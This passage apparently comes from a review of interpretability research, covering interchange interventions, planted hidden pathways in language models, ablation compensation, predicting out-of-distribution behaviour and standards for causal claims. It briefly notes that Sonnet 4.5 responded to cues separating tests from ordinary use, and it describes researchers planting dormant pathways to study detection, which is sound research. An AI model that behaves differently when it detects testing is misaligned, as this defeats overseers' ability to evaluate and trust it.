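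Grant and colleagues showed that interventions often push a network's activations outside their normal range. Suppose two activations, plotted as a point, always stay within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin. Grant and colleagues also proved that swapping coordinates can produce points outside almost any shape other than a box with sides parallel to the axes. They found that with each of three common intervention methods, the altered activations differed more from ordinary ones than ordinary ones did from one another.

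They don't regard every such departure as a problem. If later layers ignore the unusual part of the activations, it can't affect the output, and it is harmless to a claim about what those layers do as a whole. It may still matter for a claim about the steps inside them. They call a departure "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, and they give a numerical example. Four activations feed three units:

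$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network answers "A" if the sum of the three units is above 0. To turn a "B" input into an "A", a researcher adds the average difference between the two classes, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activations | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
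| A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, altered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, altered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both interventions succeed, but the first works through $u_3$, which is inactive for every ordinary input. Grant and colleagues point out that this success disappears if one moves the altered activations to the nearest mixture of genuine "A" patterns. But the network does not classify that mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), as "A" either, so a mixture of natural patterns is not necessarily natural itself. The correction also cancels the second intervention, which acted through a unit that ordinary "A" inputs activate.

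An intervention can also seem harmless in one context but change the network's behavior in another. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, "C", which depends on a separate context value. After the first intervention, the network switches to "C" once that value passes 0.75. Without the intervention, no value below 1 would cause the switch. A researcher who tested only low context values would never see the difference.

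They reduced the problem by adding a penalty that keeps altered activations close to ordinary ones with the same high-level values. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty lowered the divergence without reducing IIA. They acknowledge that the penalty shrinks harmless and pernicious divergence alike and could still leave a hidden pathway.

### Planted pathways in language models

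*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests whether anyone can recognize when an intervention succeeded in the wrong way. The researchers added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. One task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, and the other was to choose "he" or "she". Each version of a model contained 24 added units, with thresholds just above the highest value that any test sentence produced. The units were therefore inactive in ordinary runs, and the models answered as before. An intervention could activate the units, and the researchers could switch them off to see whether its success had depended on them.

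Across about 1.4 million interventions, distance from ordinary activations was a poor way to detect successes that came through the wrong mechanism. On the "he" or "she" task, two standard distance measures did worse than guessing, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that the measure ranks every wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than every genuine one. Successes through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to ordinary activations at the point of the intervention than genuine ones.

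Liu and Chen had more success by examining later units in the model. Their test reruns the model after an intervention but limits each later unit to the range it shows in ordinary runs with the same answer. If much of the decision then disappears, the decision depended on unusual activity. The test scored between 0.82 and 1 when single units left their normal range. In a harder case, where each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version of the test sometimes raised this score, but no version was reliable in the harder case.

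The experiments also confirm that search methods select hidden pathways. Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on the "he" or "she" task with planted pathways that went outside the normal range of single units, and 81% to 100% of the search's successes relied mainly on those pathways. The search still reported successes when they excluded the part of the layer with the genuine signal.

These models had been altered, so the results don't show how often the problem occurs naturally. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. This supports Wu and colleagues' side of the dispute, at least for pathways that Liu and Chen's test can detect. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of successful interventions on the verb task depended on such units when Liu and Chen barred the search from the main signal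 at the last word of the sentence. Researchers don't normally restrict a search in this way, so the 30% is a reason to check the model further, not an estimate for ordinary use.

An unequal input is therefore a fair test of the $X_2$ alignment's claim about wiring, provided the experimenter also checks which units become active. In the original five-variable model, the unequal input activates no new units, so the $X_2$ alignment is still rejected.

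### Causes that hide one another

Hidden pathways can make a false explanation succeed. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* describes how interventions can also miss a real cause when another cause is enough by itself to produce the effect. In the earlier example, $A$ and $B$ both copy $x$, and the output is 1 if either is 1, so switching off just one of them doesn't change the output.

The direction of the intervention matters here. When $x$ = 0, setting $A$ to 1 changes the output to 1, so $A$ does affect the output. Interchanges over the two inputs match the explanation "the output copies $A$" on three of four pairs, an IIA of 75%. The failure comes from putting $A$ = 0 into a run in which $B$ is still 1. A researcher who swaps values in both directions would therefore notice that the explanation is missing something.

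To find $B$ as well, she has to change both variables together. The number of combinations to test grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, and there are far more groups of three or more. Adding up the effects of single changes can miss the joint effect. On $x = 1$, each single change has an effect of 0, but changing both variables has an effect of 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that ordinary patching estimates contain such interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and the patched activations.

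Testing each link of a chain separately can mislead too, because causal dependence is not always transitive. Suppose a network has two binary inputs, $a$ and $e$, and computes

$$B = a + 2e, \qquad C = [B \ge 2]$$

Changing $a$ changes $B$, and swapping in a value of $B$ from another input can change $C$. But without such a swap, $C$ always equals $e$, so $a$ never affects it. The explanation "$a$ influences $C$ through $B$" would therefore be false, even though the wiring contains the whole path and interventions support each link separately.

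### Compensation after an ablation

An ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by zeroing its activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Rushing and Nanda (2024) that after attention heads are ablated, later components can partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. This differs from the case of two copies because the later component changes its activity in response to the ablation.

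Suppose a network computes

$$A = x, \qquad R = \max(0, x - A), \qquad o = A + 0.7R$$

In ordinary runs $R$ is 0, and $A$ supplies the entire output. If an experimenter sets $A$ to 0 on the input $x$ = 1, $R$ becomes 1 and the output is 0.7, so $A$ appears to be responsible for only 0.3 of the output. If she also holds $R$ at its usual value of 0, the output falls to 0, which shows that $A$ normally supplies all of it. But she has to know about $R$ to do this, and ordinary runs give her no reason to look for it.

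An intervention can also make a brain region seem more important to a behavior than it is. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a brain region disrupted the birds' song at once, while permanent damage to the same region caused only a temporary deficit. They explain that sudden silencing disturbs circuits downstream, so its effect does not measure the region's own contribution.

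Comparing several interventions can expose a wrong explanation that fits the result of one of them. In mice that had to remember a planned movement during a waiting period, researchers silenced a motor area in one half of the brain, and its activity recovered quickly once the silencing stopped. When they silenced the area in both halves, its activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. The first result alone fit the explanation that each half restores its own activity, but the second showed that recovery depended on the other half.

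## Does the right mechanism predict behaviour on new inputs?

A researcher who knows that a network adds its inputs can predict its output on inputs she has never tested. Jørgensen also reasons backwards from a failed prediction, taking the $X_2$ alignment's error on (1, 0) as a sign that the explanation was wrong about the mechanism from the start.

That inference also depends on the network computing its output in the same way on the new input as on the tested ones. If it doesn't, even an explanation that was right about the tested inputs can fail on the new one.

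### A network that departs on the next input

A commenter on Jørgensen's post showed how to take any explanation that holds on $n$ inputs and build another network on which it holds for the same $n$ inputs but fails on the next one.

The construction gives each input a number, $k$. Suppose a researcher has tested three inputs on a network with these rules:

$$S = x + y, \qquad D = [k > 3], \qquad O = S + D$$

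The explanation is that the network adds $x$ and $y$.

| $k$ | $(x, y)$ | $S$ | $D$ | Output | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | (4, 1) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | (1, 2) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 (wrong) |

The explanation also passes every interchange intervention on $S$ among the first three inputs, because $D$ stays at 0. Testing the fourth input shows that the explanation fails for this network, but not for the one with the rule $D = [k > 4]$, which first deviates from the explanation on the fifth. Jørgensen restated the point without numbering the inputs. One can change the output on a single untested input, for instance by making an adding network return 11 for (5, 5).

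Real networks may respond to something that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, as Sonnet 4.5 did, although they do not count a researcher's tests. A signal that an input is a test could play the role of $D$.

A failure on a new input can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong or that the network does something different there. On the fourth input above, the network still computes $S$ as the explanation claims, and the error comes from $D$, which was inactive on the tested inputs. But on (1, 0), the $X_2$ alignment fails because $X_3$ never depended on $X_2$. The wrong output looks the same in both cases, so the researcher has to check the intermediate values to tell them apart.

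One could object that the adding network's mechanism has not changed, because it always included the rule for $D$. If so, the explanation was already incomplete on the first three inputs. But unlike the $X_2$ alignment, it contained no false dependency.

A wrong prediction on a new input is still evidence that an explanation has the mechanism wrong, provided that wrong explanations fail more often than right ones. Suppose right explanations fail on 5% of new inputs and wrong ones on 50%. A researcher who thought there was a 10% chance that her explanation was wrong should raise that estimate to about 53% after one failure.

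Jørgensen thinks researchers need assumptions to exclude networks like these, and should pay more attention to which assumptions would make their methods reasonable. He sees no reason to expect causal abstraction by itself to guarantee anything about new inputs. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out whether knowing a mechanism helps with prediction in practice.

### Predicting when a language model will be right

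Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They took explanations from earlier research and asked whether these could predict when the model would answer correctly on unfamiliar kinds of input. They used five tasks:

- picking the name that occurs only once in a text
- judging whether a price lies between two bounds
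- naming the country of a city
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- following an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of Harry Potter

For each task, they changed the prompts in two ways that made the model less accurate but left the task the same. For example, they replaced common American names with the names of ancient Chinese poets, and added a fifth exam option that read "The correct answer is A".

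Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model still uses the known mechanism on a new input. In the names task, an intermediate variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. Suppose the model answers a new text with the first name. The researchers use distributed alignment search to locate the variable, and copy its activity from the new text into $m$ other texts that the model had answered correctly. If the mechanism is at work, the model should now answer each of those texts with its own first name. The score for the new text is the share of swaps that succeed:

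$$f = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{answer to text } i \text{ after the swap} = \text{answer the explanation predicts}\big]$$

When the score is high, they predict that the model's original answer was right, reasoning that an answer produced outside the usual mechanism is less likely to be correct.

Their other method, value probing, avoids the extra runs. They train a classifier to predict the variable's value from the part of the network that represents it, using inputs that the model answered correctly. The score for a new input is the classifier's confidence in the most likely value. For instance, if the activity lies between the patterns for "first" and "second", confidence is low and they expect the model to make an error.

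They compared these methods with two older ones. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The other trains a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones, whether or not the activations it reads play any part in the task. They measured success by AUC-ROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

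| Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy | Best score from the model's own confidence | Best probe that ignores the mechanism | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| City prompts with Japanese labels | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.812 | 0.939 |
| Misleading fifth exam option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.810 |
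| Harry Potter question reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and improved the average score by 13.84% over the older methods. Value probing was only occasionally competitive. Results on the original prompts were more mixed. For exam questions, the model's own confidence scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.785. The exam covers subjects from law to algebra, and the explanation describes only the multiple-choice format they share.

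Another comparison helps to show that the mechanism itself matters. Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on different parts of the network. With Chinese names, the probe on the variable from the explanation scored 0.806, and the probe on activity outside it scored 0.541.

The city prompts also varied in how unfamiliar they were, because their example cities came from different countries. The model's accuracy was 89% with examples from Vietnam and 72% with examples from Suriname. The best score from the model's confidence fell from 0.933 for Vietnam to 0.739 for Suriname, while the score from counterfactual simulation stayed at about 0.93.

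The experiments are good evidence that a mechanism found on familiar inputs remains informative on unfamiliar ones, even if the model doesn't always keep using it. Counterfactual simulation works because it can detect when the model stops using the mechanism, which is the possibility the commenter's construction raises. But it predicts only whether an answer will be right, so a researcher who knows that the model has stopped using its usual mechanism still doesn't know what it will answer.

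In the price task, the mechanism may change even from one ordinary input to another. According to the explanation, the model checks both the lower bound and the upper bound. Huang and colleagues observed that if the lower-bound check fails, the model may answer "no" without checking the upper bound.

The study also did not compare a correct explanation with a false one that fits the familiar inputs equally well, so it does not test Jørgensen's claim directly. In the five-variable example, counterfactual simulation could miss the false alignment. The new input (1, 0) gives an output of 1, so an experimenter who infers the middle variable from the output expects it to be 1. When she copies $X_3$ = 1 into (0, 0), the output becomes 1. The test succeeds under both alignments because both pair the middle variable with $X_3$. If she instead infers the middle variable's value from the input, the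 $X_2$ alignment gives 0 and the swap contradicts it. Huang and colleagues allow either method.

Parts of the network with a higher IIA were better at predicting whether the model's answer was correct, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some parts in earlier layers had a high IIA but predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model easily computes the values stored there whether or not its final answer is right. They propose using predictive success to choose between candidate locations with a similar IIA.

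### Matching claims to evidence

Experiments on a few kinds of new input cannot cover everything a network may meet later. Joshi and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should say exactly which claim their evidence supports. They rely on a ladder of causal questions devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which they illustrate with a model's refusals:

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports |
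|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations accompany refusals? | A probe can read refusal from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusals under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt. Which change would have made it refuse? | The change would have worked on this prompt |

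Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher rung. Even a counterfactual result applies to a single prompt, and extending it to other prompts requires a model of how the network works. That model is the additional premise in Jørgensen's inference from old inputs to new ones.

Evidence from the right rung can also fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the quantity they are measuring (the estimand) and the explanations they cannot tell apart with their evidence (the equivalence class). For the $X_2$ alignment on equal inputs, the estimand could be IIA for swaps of $Y_2$. The equivalence class would then include all four maps that compute $Y_1$ from the two inputs.

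In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the 185 claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. Most of these claims were one rung too high on the causal ladder, typically because researchers had changed a component, observed an effect and then called the component "the circuit". Another 12.4% of all claims were two rungs too high, as when researchers wrote that "the model encodes" something because a probe had succeeded. Claims in abstracts were no more overstated than those in the rest of the papers.

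These figures depend on how one reads ordinary scientific language. Excusing conventional phrases such as "the circuit" lowers the main figure from 53.5% to 47.0%. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations under human supervision. When Joshi and colleagues reran the model with a fixed prompt, it found excessive wording in only 41.9% of claims. Seven language models agreed only moderately about how strong the wording was.

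Joshi and colleagues do not treat these phrases consistently. They tell annotators to treat "encodes" as a sign of a counterfactual claim, but their checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. Some of the gaps they counted would disappear under the checklist's reading. They warn against using the study as evidence that published findings are unreliable, since they measured what a reader might take from the wording and not whether the findings were correct.

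Authors using the checklist state the estimand, the rung of the method and the rung of the claim. They also state the alternatives they have not ruled out, the conditions they varied, and a scope condition, which says where the claim applies "and not beyond". For the $X_2$ alignment, a researcher would give the scope as "inputs with $x_1 = x_2$" and list "$X_1$ may be the source instead" as an alternative. If that alternative were left out, a reader could take the alignment's correct predictions as support for the claim that $X_2$ is the source.

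### Disclosing what a causal claim assumes

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) similarly argue that interpretability researchers who use causal language should state their identification assumptions, which must be true for the evidence to support the causal claim. Economists normally state such assumptions when they estimate the effect of a policy, so that critics can challenge them.

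They object to reporting a good test score instead of explaining why it singles out one mechanism. For activation patching, the missing assumptions include that the patch does not work through a dormant pathway and that the components found account for every causal route. For alignment search, researchers assume that the optimizer has found a real correspondence and not a spurious one that happens to give a high IIA.

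Their protocol has five requirements. Authors should:

- state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim
- name the strategy that supports it
- list the assumptions in a numbered section
- test each core assumption, analyse what happens if it is violated, or say what finding would count against it
- explain how the conclusions would change if key assumptions fail

Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that none had a section devoted to identification assumptions. Five papers treated a test score as causal support, three partly did so, and two distinguished test scores from causal support. Lin and Liu selected the papers deliberately, and one person coded them.

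A larger audit of 30 papers also reported no sections on assumptions, but its two coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. This result adds little, because an abstract can't show whether the full paper contains such a section. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers substituted a test score for an assumption, depending on how strictly the coders' disagreements are resolved.

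The $X_2$ alignment needs a scope condition, $x_1 = x_2$, and a separate assumption that $X_3$ gets its value from $X_2$ and not from another variable that always has the same value as $X_2$. Writing down the assumption does not make it true, but a critic then knows to test it by changing $X_2$ alone.

To predict behaviour on new inputs, a researcher would also have to state the assumption that the network still uses the mechanism on those inputs. Counterfactual simulation is one way to test this assumption.

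Lin and Liu expect some researchers to call formal disclosure premature, or to respond with boilerplate. They reply that they do not prescribe a particular causal theory, and that reviewers should look for assumptions accompanied by real tests. Researchers who only want to describe a network can avoid the requirement by dropping causal language.

### What a statistical certificate covers

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses the uncertainty in a reported score. Researchers usually calculate IIA from a sample of interventions, and they may stop sampling when the result looks good. Asiaee's method gives a range that contains the true score with a stated probability.

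The researcher begins by declaring an input distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and an intervention distribution $\Pi$. Together these specify which tests the claim is about and how often each occurs. If $Y$ is 1 when the explanation and the network agree and 0 when they don't, the true IIA is the average over the declared tests:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X, I) \sim \mathcal{D} \times \Pi}\big[Y(X, I)\big]$$

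If she fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance, the observed average $\hat\theta_n$ satisfies the following with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

$$\big|\hat\theta_n - \theta\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A researcher could certify the $X_2$ alignment in this way. Suppose she draws bases and sources with equal probability from (0, 0) and (1, 1) and always swaps $Y_2$. Every test succeeds, so the observed average is 1. For 95% confidence and a margin of 0.05, the formula requires 738 tests, after which she can certify an IIA of at least 95%. This is correct, because the true IIA for these tests is 100%. She could certify the same IIA for the $X_1$ alignment after the same number of tests.

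This formula is not valid if she looks at the results repeatedly and stops when she likes. For that case, Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often she checks. The simplest version needs 4,172 tests to certify 95% when every test succeeds. A version that accounts for how little the scores vary needs only 125.

Changing the declared tests changes what the $X_2$ alignment can earn:

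| Declared inputs | Declared interventions | True IIA of the $X_2$ alignment |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often | Swap $Y_2$ | 100% |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often | Swap $Y_1$ or $Y_2$, equally often | 75% |
| All four inputs, equally often | Swap $Y_2$ | 50% |
| 1% of inputs have $x_1 \ne x_2$ | Swap $Y_2$ | 99% |

The $X_1$ alignment scores 100% in every row. In the last row, the $X_2$ alignment fails whenever the source has unequal inputs, but such sources are rare enough that she could still certify an IIA of 95%. The certificate concerns an average, so an alignment can fail completely on an uncommon kind of input and still be certified. The certificate also no longer applies if such inputs become common.

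How closely a simplified network matches the original can depend on the declared interventions. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a network that recognizes handwritten digits, keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each of these units had a 10% chance of being swapped, the simplified and full networks agreed in about 99% of tests, and 252 tests were enough to certify 95% agreement. When the chance was 50%, they agreed in about 69%. Asiaee acknowledges that the method can estimate a score but does not establish whether the explanation captures the causal structure.

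Asiaee also lets researchers search for failures by choosing later interventions in the light of earlier results. To keep the certificate about the declared tests, each result receives a weight:

$$w = \frac{\Pi(I)}{q(I)}$$

Here $q(I)$ is the probability with which the researcher actually chose the intervention $I$. If she declared only swaps of $Y_2$ but also tries swapping $Y_1$, the $X_2$ alignment will fail some of the new tests. $\Pi$ gives those swaps probability 0, so their weight is also 0 and the failures don't change the certificate.
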